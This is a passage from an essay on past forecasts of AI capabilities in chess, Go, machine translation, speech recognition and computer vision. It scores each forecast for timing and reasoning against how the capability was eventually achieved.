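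For the rematch in 1997, the team more than doubled the number of chips, to 480. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches. In three minutes the machine could look about twelve half-moves ahead along every line, and much further where one side's moves were forced. But the team thought the search was already good enough, and spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function. They increased the number of features it recognised from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Some of the new features dealt with mistakes from the 1996 match or from practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The team also adjusted the features' weights between games, so Kasparov could not count on finding the same weakness twice. Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½.

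Deep Blue had a great deal of knowledge, so its success did not refute what Berliner and his co-authors had said about search without knowledge. The evaluation function of its predecessor, Deep Thought, had only about 120 adjustable parameters. Hsu describes a test in which a hardware bug and a low clock rate slowed a single Deep Blue chip to about the speed of the fastest commercial program on a personal computer, nearly removing the effect of speed. The chip still beat two of the top commercial programs 10–0, so its advantage must have come from better evaluation and better rules for where to search.

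The extrapolation from speed also did badly. Deep Blue was about 170 times as fast as Deep Thought, enough to search nearly three half-moves deeper. At the old rate of 200 points per half-move, that should have added more than 550 points. But Deep Thought had performed at a little over 2600 and Deep Blue performed at about 2875 against Kasparov, a gain of less than 300 points, some of which came from the added knowledge. Six games are too few to measure performance well, as Hsu warned, but the results don't suggest that each half-move was still worth 200 points.

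The 1990 paper's pessimism about time was less justified. A machine beat the champion seven years later, and a small team was able to put the missing knowledge on a chip. Faster machines were also possible. Hsu noted that anyone willing to pay could have used the same chips to build a machine more than a hundred times as fast as Deep Blue. Nobody tested whether such a machine could have won with the 1996 evaluation function. Berliner and his co-authors were right that knowledge mattered, but they gave readers little reason to expect a computer champion within the decade.

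### Levy's bet and the expert forecasts

In 1968 David Levy, a British chess player and International Master, bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. *Chess and Informatics* gives the stake as $1,000 and names John McCarthy and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon's collaborator, as the other bettors. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) put the stake at $2,000. By then Levy was less sure of himself and said, "I'd need odds the next time."

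Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the Northwestern program 4½ to 1½, though he lost one game, the first a master had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. The Star Tribune reported that he then offered to renew the bet for five years and found no takers. Anyone who accepted would have lost, since in 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, one of the best programs of the day, 4–0. Hsu thought that the two were about equally strong and that Levy won by exploiting typical computer weaknesses. Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0 in December 1989, so his ten-year forecast would have held for another eleven years.

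Forecasts of when a computer would become world champion varied much more. At the 1982 North American Computer Chess Championship, the organiser, Monroe Newborn, expected it within five years. The tournament director, Michael Valvo, expected it to take ten years, and the Spracklens, a couple who wrote the home-computer program Sargon, expected fifteen. Thompson expected more than twenty. The most common answer was around the year 2000, though some thought it would never happen.

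The Spracklens had the year right. Newborn was ten years too early, Valvo was five years too early, and Thompson was at least five years too late. Thompson's error is surprising because he had the best measurements. In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), he recalled estimating in the early 1980s that a program looking twelve or thirteen half-moves ahead would be world class. He said this after Deep Blue's victory, so he may have remembered the estimate as more accurate than it was, but the figure fits his forecast. Belle could look about eight half-moves ahead. Each additional half-move took six times the work, so looking four or five further ahead would require a machine 1,300 to 7,800 times as fast. If speed doubled every two years, reaching that speed would take 21 to 26 years.

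Deep Blue was about 1,300 times as fast as Belle and did look twelve half-moves ahead. So Thompson's estimate of what the task required was good, but he misjudged how soon someone would build a machine that met it. IBM had paid for hundreds of specialized chess chips instead of waiting for ordinary computers to become fast enough.

Marsland describes a panel discussion of the same question two years after the 1982 forecasts. Newborn still predicted a computer champion in five years. The programmers Tony Scherzer and Robert Hyatt expected one around the end of the century, and Thompson said only that "eventually, it is inevitable". Marsland was the most pessimistic, answering "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known". In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster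 Bent Larsen ten months later.

### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 361-point board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Programmers who had succeeded at chess expected Go to be much harder. Thompson (1990), in the preface to a book on computer chess, hoped that Go might be more useful to artificial intelligence than chess had been, now that technology was making computers good at chess. Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer, who edited the book, wrote in their foreword that the search methods used for chess did not seem to suit Go, and that Go would need more knowledge.

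People usually attributed the difficulty of computer Go to the number of possible moves. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, so searching eight half-moves ahead with ideal pruning means examining 2 × 250⁴, or about eight billion, lines of play. That is 2,600 times as many as in chess, but a computer as fast as Deep Blue would need only about a minute. Searching twelve half-moves ahead would take it 45 days, which is too long to be practical.

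Even the shallower search would have been of little use in Go, because the program would have had no good way to evaluate who was ahead in the positions it reached. Counting the pieces gives a fair first estimate in chess, but Go stones are all alike, and whether a group survives may depend on a fight dozens of moves later. Pruning also requires some judgement, because it works well only if the program tries good moves early.

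In 1997, Hut guessed that computers would need a hundred years to master Go, and The New York Times estimated that a computer would take a year and a half to choose one move. Both figures reflected the number of possible moves. Hsu was more cautious in 1999, saying only that Go might stay well beyond computers in the near future.

In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom published a way to score a Go position without a formula. His program finished the game from that position many times, with largely random moves, and counted how often each side won. No formula was needed because it is easy to tell who has won a finished game of Go. The program then spent more time on the moves that had done best so far. This method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, produced programs that played like strong amateurs, but in 2013 the best of them still needed a head start of about four stones against professionals.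 Coulom told *Wired* in 2014 that it might take ten more years for a program to beat the best players on equal terms, but one did so two years later.

David Silver, Aja Huang and their colleagues at Google DeepMind trained neural networks to supply the missing judgement in AlphaGo, which they describe in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). They trained one network to propose moves, using about 30 million positions from strong players' games, until it chose the same move as the human player 57% of the time. They then improved it by having it play against itself, and used examples from those games to train another network to estimate the winner from a position.

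AlphaGo combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search. It concentrated on the moves the first network proposed, and scored each new position by averaging the second network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end from there.

On its own and without looking ahead, the first network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that used Monte Carlo tree search. The complete system beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, examining thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It beat Lee Se-dol 4–1 in March 2016.

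AlphaGo still needed a lot of computing power, much of it to train its networks before the game began. Training took about four weeks on fifty graphics chips. No one in 1997 had chips like these, or an online collection of so many expert games. The forecasters of the 1990s were therefore right that Go was out of reach at the time and that mastering it would take something like a human player's feel for patterns. But they wrongly assumed that programmers would have to work out this knowledge themselves.

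The same approach works in chess, where judgement can replace much of the search. Researchers trained a network on the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess program, and it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on the site Lichess without any explicit search. Alsakka (2026) measured the trade-off with a much smaller network. Playing without search, this network had a rating of 2448 against versions of Stockfish. A Monte Carlo search of 800 simulations per move added 286 points, and each further doubling of the number of simulations added about 55.

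### The four marks for chess and Go

The experts in 1982 agreed that programs were not yet good enough but disagreed about how long that would last, so their forecasts differ mainly in their marks for timing. Only Thompson also gets a mark for his reason, because he recalled estimating how far ahead a world-class program would have to look. The 1990 claim about search and knowledge gets "partly" for timing because a champion program arrived soon afterward, but only after its builders had added the knowledge that the claim said was missing.

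| Claim | When and how the capability came | Limit real? | Blocked? | Timing right? | Reason right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950, Shannon: no machine can play perfectly by examining every game | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1950, Shannon: examining every move is too slow for good play | Expert level in 1979, master in 1983; pruning and faster machines | Yes | Yes | No date given | Partly |
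| 1968, Levy: no computer will beat him within ten years | 1989; faster search | Yes | Yes | Yes | None given |
| 1982, Newborn: a computer champion within five years | 1997; fast search with hand-built evaluation | Yes | Yes | No, too early | None given |
| 1982, Valvo: within ten years | As above | Yes | Yes | No, too early | None given |
| 1982, the Spracklens: within fifteen years | As above | Yes | Yes | Yes | None given |
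| 1982, Thompson: more than twenty years | As above | Yes | Yes | No, too late | Yes |
| 1984: never, or not until the limits on human skill are known | As above | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1988, Kasparov: no computer will beat a grandmaster before 2000 | 1988; faster search | Yes | No | No | None given |
| 1990, Kasparov: the very best players can exploit a fast machine's weaknesses | 1997; more knowledge, adjusted between games | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
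| 1990, Berliner and co-authors: search without more knowledge will not bring championship chess | 1997; more of both | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| 1990: Go needs knowledge more than search | 2016; learned evaluation guiding a search | Yes | Yes | No date given | Yes |
| 1997: a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half per move | As above | Yes | Yes | No date given | No |
| 1997, Hut: perhaps a hundred years for Go | As above | Yes | Yes | No | None given |
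| 1999: Go may stay out of reach in the near future | As above | Yes | Yes | Yes | None given |
| 2014, Coulom: perhaps ten more years for Go | As above | Yes | Yes | No | None given |

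## Did translation and speech recognition need knowledge no machine could hold?

AlphaGo's designers did not have to write down what strong Go players know, because the program learned it from their games. Translation and speech recognition posed a similar problem on a much larger scale. In the 1950s and 1960s, well-informed critics argued that a machine could not reliably translate a page or take dictation without knowing a great deal about the world, and that nobody could give it that knowledge. Their prediction held in practice for roughly half a century.

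### The box in the pen

In June 1952, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was, by his own account, probably the only person in the world working on machine translation more than half-time. By the end of the decade he had visited nearly all the major American research groups, and he reviewed their work in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). His best-known argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

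The argument has five steps:

1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen. A translator usually has to choose, because few languages use one word for both.
2. Readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen.
3. This fact is not in the passage, and no dictionary or grammar program of the time contained it.
4. Other sentences depend on other facts, so the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.
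5. Nobody could supply one, because the facts people know have no end. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

Bar-Hillel also rejected the mathematician Warren Weaver's 1949 suggestion that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of its neighbours. He argued that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. A program that took "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" meant the writing tool would correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand", but would mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means an enclosure.

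He admitted that he did not know how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they occurred at all, a translation service would need a human editor to match the quality of an average qualified translator. He also warned that partial success was misleading, because the hard words would be the ones left unresolved. A program might cut the possible translations of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty and still leave four of these words with three possible translations each.

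Bar-Hillel was inconsistent about how long the obstacle would last. He ruled out high-quality automatic translation for "the foreseeable future" in the appendix, but called it unattainable "altogether" in the main survey. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach" that of qualified translators.

Bar-Hillel was right that choosing between the two meanings of "pen" depends on knowledge from outside the passage, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write this knowledge into the machine. Ordinary text reflects it, since people often write about toys in playpens and seldom about boxes in writing pens. A program trained on enough text can therefore learn much of what he wanted from an encyclopedia.

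He had come close to this idea himself. In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951), he wrote that automatic translation would need either the frequencies of word sequences or a "learning" organ. He set the frequencies aside because German alone probably had billions of two-word sequences, and no linguist knew how common they were. Two years later, in *Machine Translation* (1953), he said the machine would need to store trillions of bits, or learn, or both. This was a good estimate of what was needed. A neural network with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, and it learns the values of those parameters.

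### What ALPAC said

In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise the three government agencies funding translation research. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee reported that no machine had produced useful translations of general scientific text without human help, and that "none is in immediate prospect". It thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely but did not rule one out. It did not claim that machine translation was impossible, though people often remember the report as proof of that. It also quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be practical and economical.

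The committee had good evidence about the translation systems of its day. One system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets" in an article on space biology. In a reading test with physics texts, readers of unedited machine output were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than readers of human translations. Editing the output helped, but in the committee's own trial it took as long as translating from scratch.

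Much of the report is about cost and demand. A government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. It charged $16 per thousand English words, while the Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words and took an average of 109 days. Over ten years the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research, more than it spent on all translation in a year. ALPAC saw no reason to spend so much to mechanise a small industry that already had too many workers.

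The committee still wanted research to continue "in the name of science". Pierce proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Funding for translation itself became scarce, though a few projects survived. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA were among the institutions that still had one.

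ALPAC judged the technology more accurately than the market. It dismissed a long queue for one programme's free translations because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". The committee estimated American spending on translation at about $22 million a year, which bought roughly a billion words at $20 per thousand. Half a century later, in 2016, Google said its free service was translating more than 100 billion words a day.

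### Pierce on speech

Three years after ALPAC's report, Pierce published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Machines of the time had tiny vocabularies. *Science News* reported in 1967 on an IBM device that recognised the words "one" to "nine", and by 1969 the best programs recognised about a hundred words with 95% accuracy.

Pierce argued that better analysis of sounds would not be enough, because people do not hear every word and guess much of what a speaker says from the topic and their knowledge of the language. Furui (2015), in his own *Whither Speech Recognition?*, retells one of Pierce's examples, in which native English speakers on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a fluent foreign speaker cannot. Pierce concluded that a general dictation machine was "simply impossible" unless it had a native speaker's intelligence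 and knowledge of English. He also saw no economically sound use for recognisers with small vocabularies.

Like Bar-Hillel, Pierce correctly identified what machines lacked but overestimated what it would take to provide it. A recogniser has to guess from context, but it can guess quite well without a native speaker's intelligence. Many researchers in the early 1970s shared his view, expecting that using knowledge of grammar and meaning might require breakthroughs in artificial intelligence. As late as 1989, the Bell Labs paper *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* called transcription "arguably impossible" without some ability to understand the message.

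The letter led Bell Labs to stop its research on speech recognition. According to Furui, the work resumed a few years later, when a researcher named Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. In 1992 AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, found it economical to begin using a recogniser that knew only five phrases, such as "collect" and "calling card", to handle calls that had needed an operator.

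### Guessing from counts

During the 1970s a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek began to treat speech recognition as a problem of probability. For a recorded sound *a*, their program looked for the words *w* that gave the largest value of

P(*w*) × P(*a* | *w*).

The first factor is the probability that anyone would say those words, which the program estimated by counting short word sequences in a large body of text. The second is the probability that someone who says those words will produce that sound. "An ice cube" and "a nice cube" sound the same, so the second factor is about the same for both. The first factor is higher for "an ice cube" because that phrase is much more common. The program uses word counts to make the kind of guess Pierce had in mind, without any knowledge of ice.

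Around 1990 Jelinek's colleagues Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and others applied the same formula to translation. The French sentence took the place of the sound, and the program searched for the English sentence most likely to have produced it. They trained it on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French.

Nobody told the program which words matched. Suppose it has only two examples, "la boîte" beside "the box" and "la balle" beside "the ball". It first treats all pairings within an example as equally likely, so it gives "box" a probability of 1/2 of producing "boîte" and 1/2 of producing "la". But "the" appears in both examples, so its probability is split among three French words, with 1/2 for "la" and 1/4 each for "boîte" and "balle". "Box" is now more likely than "the" to produce "boîte", and in the next round its probability of doing so rises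 to 4/7. With further rounds, that probability approaches 1.

An early version of IBM's system acceptably translated about half of a small set of test sentences. Statistical translation became broadly useful only in the 2000s, when the web provided far more text and Google offered the results free. In 2007 Google's engineers described a system that used counts of up to 300 billion word sequences, the sort of information Bar-Hillel had thought out of reach in 1951.

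A program that relies on counts of short sequences does not use a word ten words away, even if that word settles the meaning of "pen". Neural translation, which several groups developed in 2014, removed this restriction. One network turns the whole source sentence into lists of numbers, and another uses them to produce the translation word by word. A technique called *attention* lets the second network give more weight to the source words that matter for the next word. These networks also use word order, so they can distinguish an inkstand in a pen from a pen in an inkstand.

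Google began switching its main language pairs to neural translation in 2016. On simple, isolated sentences, its human raters found about 60% fewer errors than with the old system. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network built mainly from attention, which became the basis of large language models. These models learn mostly from untranslated text, which gives them much more of the knowledge that Bar-Hillel said translation needed. One test of such knowledge uses pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big". The program has to identify which object "it" refers to. Translating the sentences into French requires the same choice, because the French words for "trophy" and "suitcase" have different genders. In 2019 a neural language model got 90% of the standard set right.

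Most of this progress came from more text, faster computers and better ways of learning from examples, and little of it came from the linguistic theory that ALPAC had hoped would improve translation.

Bar-Hillel did foresee one drawback. In his 1960 survey, he warned against programs that choose the most frequent translation when they are unsure, because their output would be smooth enough to hide the mistakes. When neural systems mistranslate a sentence, the result is often fluent, so a reader who does not know the original language cannot notice the error.

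### Human parity

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional translators at translating Chinese news stories into English. Bilingual judges had scored single sentences without knowing which were the machine's, and rated its translations as highly as the professionals'.

Other researchers soon challenged the result. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare the same translations. The translators showed no clear preference on accuracy when they saw one sentence at a time, but preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. For instance, a machine that translates each sentence separately may translate a name in two different ways, which readers can't notice from a single sentence. Antonio Toral and colleagues found that half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which made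 them easier to translate back. The human translations were better than the machine's on sentences originally written in Chinese.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the main annual tests, now avoids both problems by using whole documents written in the source language. In 2025 it also selected difficult texts where it had enough material. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the human translation was in the top group for only six of fifteen language pairs. In the other nine, at least one machine ranked above it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. Literary texts were the easiest, although ALPAC had judged literature probably unsuited to machine translation. However, the English literary text was an amateur story from the web, so the result is weak evidence about great novels.

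By 2025, machines in many language pairs translated as well as an average qualified translator, which was the standard Bar-Hillel set in 1960. These results don't show that machines translate better than the best human translators, because the organisers commissioned only one human translation of each text, and some were probably better than others.

Translation systems are now so good that they are hard to test. Most automatic scores compare a machine's output with a human translation, so they are unreliable when the human translation is worse. In 2025 one system came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, yet human judges placed it well below the leaders. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that two common measures reversed the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of systems after researchers swapped names in the human translations used for scoring.

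Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the best systems had mostly "solved" an older WMT test, but that the new 2026 test was much harder. Some entrants in 2026 used language models for every stage. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes several translations of each passage, revising as it goes, and then has language models compare them in pairs and vote for the best. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) ranked the 2026 entries automatically, with strong general-purpose systems near the top and small open models near the bottom.

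### Where machines still do badly

Speech was the hardest material in the 2025 translation tests. The organisers took clips of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube and supplied transcripts made by OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. Kocmi and colleagues think errors in these transcripts probably caused much of the difficulty. Whisper sometimes produced text nobody had spoken, and the organisers then had to use an older version.

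Microsoft claimed human parity in speech recognition in 2016, when its recogniser got 5.9% of words wrong in a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, the same rate as professional transcribers. Recognisers had taken a long time to cope with everyday conditions. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, wrote that they did reasonably well with careful speakers in quiet rooms, but that even slight noise could make them much worse. In 2025 there was still a gap between good and everyday conditions, though a smaller one. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, then one of the most accurate English recognisers, got about 1.6% of words wrong in clearly read audiobooks and about 10% wrong in recordings of meetings.

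Speech recognisers also make more errors on accents and languages that are rare in their training data. In a 2020 study, five commercial recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white speakers. In November 2025 Meta released a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. It got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them, but its error rate was higher in the several hundred others.

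In translation, too, quality depends on how much text a system can learn from. The 2026 tests added Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, which few people write in (Kocmi, *WMT26 General MT shared task*, 2026). Specialised vocabulary is another weak point, even in widely spoken languages. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that, in a test on English scientific texts with Turkish translations, models were still well behind human experts at using the terms that experts had prescribed.

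### The four marks for translation and speech

Readable machine translation became widely available about 45 years after Bar-Hillel's paper, and translation between major languages became good after about 55. General dictation software reached personal computers 28 years after Pierce's letter, and a recogniser matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations after 47. A funder could have relied on either man to predict what machines would do in the next ten or twenty years. They misled people only in their claims about what was impossible, or what a machine would have to be like.

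ALPAC's reason is rated "no" because the committee expected progress to depend on a better understanding of language. The 1989 claim is rated "no" for blocking because researchers already had the statistical methods that made dictation possible.

| Claim | When and how the capability came | Limit real? | Blocked? | Timing right? | Reason right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953, Bar-Hillel: accurate automatic translation needs trillions of bits, or learning, or both, and is not near | Good from about 2016; neural networks learning from text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
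| 1960, Bar-Hillel: not in the foreseeable future, because nobody can supply the knowledge | As above | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 1960 and 1962, Bar-Hillel: machines will never match qualified translators | 2020s, for many language pairs; large language models | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| 1966, ALPAC: no useful machine translation of general scientific text soon | Readable in the 2000s, good from about 2016; learning from translated text | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
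| 1969, Pierce: no general speech recognition for some time, because it takes a native speaker's intelligence | Dictation in the 1990s, conversation in the 2010s; learning from recordings and text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 1969, Pierce: small vocabularies have no sound economic use | 1992; five phrases for telephone calls | Yes | Yes | No date given | None given |
| 1989, Bell Labs: transcription is arguably impossible without some understanding | Dictation in the 1990s; word statistics | Yes | No | No | No |

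## Was computer vision held back by processing power?

Critics of machine translation and speech recognition mostly agreed that the machines lacked knowledge, but researchers in computer vision disagreed about what was missing. Many founders of AI thought that existing computers were fast enough and that nobody had found the right ideas yet. Hans Moravec, who began working on robot vision at Stanford in the early 1970s, thought the computers were about a million times too slow.

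### Power or ideas

In 1966 Seymour Papert planned to have MIT students build a large part of a visual system in one summer. A few years later, MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Moravec wrote in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Lighthill complained in 1973 that telling everyday objects apart took too much computer time.

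Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, tried to measure the shortfall in processing power. He treated the million fibres of the optic nerve as a million points of an image. He guessed from the thickness of the visual cortex that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations, such as detecting an edge, to each point ten times a second, or ten billion operations a second in total. The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to apply one operation to a million points, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut this to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation everywhere. He separately estimated that matching the whole brain would take about a million PDP-10s, and he expected falling prices to close the gap in about ten years.

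John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, was unconvinced. He wrote in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that current ideas might not produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power, while existing computers might manage it with good enough programs. Muehlhauser found that McCarthy told a reporter the next year that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

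McCarthy's best argument, based on Moravec's own numbers, was that a slow computer can still run a working program, only slowly. If vision takes a thousand operations per point, a PDP-10 could fully process a million-point picture in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if brute force could solve vision, he should have been able to show it on one picture.

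In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec replied that the hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning, but that it was "preposterous" to think so for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. That data rate explains why a robot could not see in real time, but not why a computer could not interpret a single photograph overnight. He gave a better answer in the 1976 essay, arguing that researchers needed processing power to test competing methods.

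### The retina estimate

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, based a more careful estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

1. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of an image, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. This is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
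4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

The last step is the weakest. Moravec's 1998 paper gives figures of 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Scaling by neuron count instead of volume would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000, making the answer a hundred times smaller. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled by neuron count and arrived at 10 trillion operations a second. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains that he later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

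The second step depends on the assumed method. In a 1985 *Byte* article quoted in the forum thread *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, John Stevens estimated that a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to simulate ten milliseconds of one retinal cell. The retina has at least ten million such cells, so simulating them all in real time would take more than a hundred billion Crays. Moravec thought one Cray 2 could do the retina's job, because he wanted only to match its output, whereas Stevens wanted to reproduce the physics of each cell.

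Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's processing power. He rated its chess chips as equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the comparison adds little support for his estimate.

Other estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously. Grace (2015) priced the hardware needed to match a brain under several of them, and the results ranged from three dollars to one trillion dollars an hour. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gave a 30% chance that hardware matching a brain at a similar cost already existed.

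### What happened to Moravec's dates

The 1976 forecast failed. Computers became much cheaper, but AI laboratories used the savings to buy more machines instead of faster ones. Moravec found that a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS available in 1960 and still had about 1 MIPS in 1990.

His later hardware forecasts did well. In 1988 he expected 10 trillion operations a second from a $10 million supercomputer before 2010, and from a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Virginia Tech passed the first mark by 2004 with 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 graphics card for video games, could do over 10 trillion floating-point operations a second in 2017.

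In 1998 Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 trillion instructions a second before 2030. The RTX 5090 graphics card reached 105 trillion floating-point operations a second in January 2025, though at $1,999 it cost twice what he had in mind for a whole computer. Instructions and floating-point operations are different measures, and by Grace's conversion his target was about 30 trillion floating-point operations a second, which a $549 card could do by March 2025.

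He was wrong about the rate of growth and about memory. In 1998 he thought computer performance was doubling every year, but Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that the performance of graphics chips per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. He also assumed that memory would keep pace with speed, which would give a brain-sized computer 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about 3,000 times less.

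The forecasts of what computers would be able to see were less accurate. Moravec concluded from thirty years of experiments that 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road and 10,000 MIPS to find objects in clutter. Home computers had about 10,000 MIPS by 2009. Yet in 2010 the best program in a large recognition contest failed to name the main object in 28% of photographs, even with five guesses. In 1991 Moravec also expected robots with a billion operations a second to be cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals by about 2010. Such robots did not appear, partly because good hands were hard to build. McCarthy was right that enough processing power would not produce vision by itself.

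### What Minsky and Papert proved

Computer vision eventually succeeded with neural networks, which many researchers had given up on twice. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, a machine that would learn to recognise patterns. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) quotes his expectation that such devices would ultimately translate languages and collate military intelligence.

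A perceptron has fixed detectors that each take input from part of an image. It multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds the results and returns "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only this single layer of weights.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron cannot answer some simple questions about an image, however it is trained, if each of its detectors examines only a few points. It can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector examines every point. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs detectors that examine more points as the image grows.

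The smallest case is the exclusive-or, which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the inputs have weights *a* and *b*, and the threshold is *t*. The weights must meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer is "no", so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only the first on, the answer is "yes", so *a* > *t*.
- With only the second on, the answer is "yes", so *b* > *t*.
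- With both on, the answer is "no", so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

The second and third conditions imply that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t*. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights work.

Adding one unit that switches on only when both inputs are on, with a weight of −2, solves the problem. With *a* = *b* = 1 and a threshold of ½, the totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is correct. But the extra unit gives the network a middle layer, and in 1969 nobody had a practical way to train one.

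Minsky and Papert kept the theorem separate from their opinion about larger networks. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending perceptrons to many layers was sterile, and they wrote that researchers should confirm or reject this. Many readers took the book as a proof against all neural networks. Muehlhauser cites a standard textbook's account that funding for neural network research soon "dwindled to almost nothing". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, a method for training the middle layers, and networks trained this way learned the exclusive-or.

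### Vanishing gradients

Backpropagation works backwards from the error in a network's output. For each weight, it calculates the *gradient*, which is how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weight in proportion. The gradient for an early layer is a product that includes a factor for every later layer. In 1991, Sepp Hochreiter showed that this product often shrinks towards zero.

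The units of the time passed their input through an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than ¼. If the connections have a strength of 1 and every unit is at the steepest point of its curve, each layer shrinks the gradient to ¼ of its size, and ten layers shrink it to (¼)¹⁰, or about one millionth. A training step that changes a weight at the end of the network by 0.01 then changes one ten layers earlier by about 0.00000001. The early layers, which have to learn to detect edges and textures, hardly learn at all. Stronger connections can cause the opposite problem. If each layer multiplies the gradient by 1.5, the gradient grows 58-fold over ten layers and training becomes unstable.

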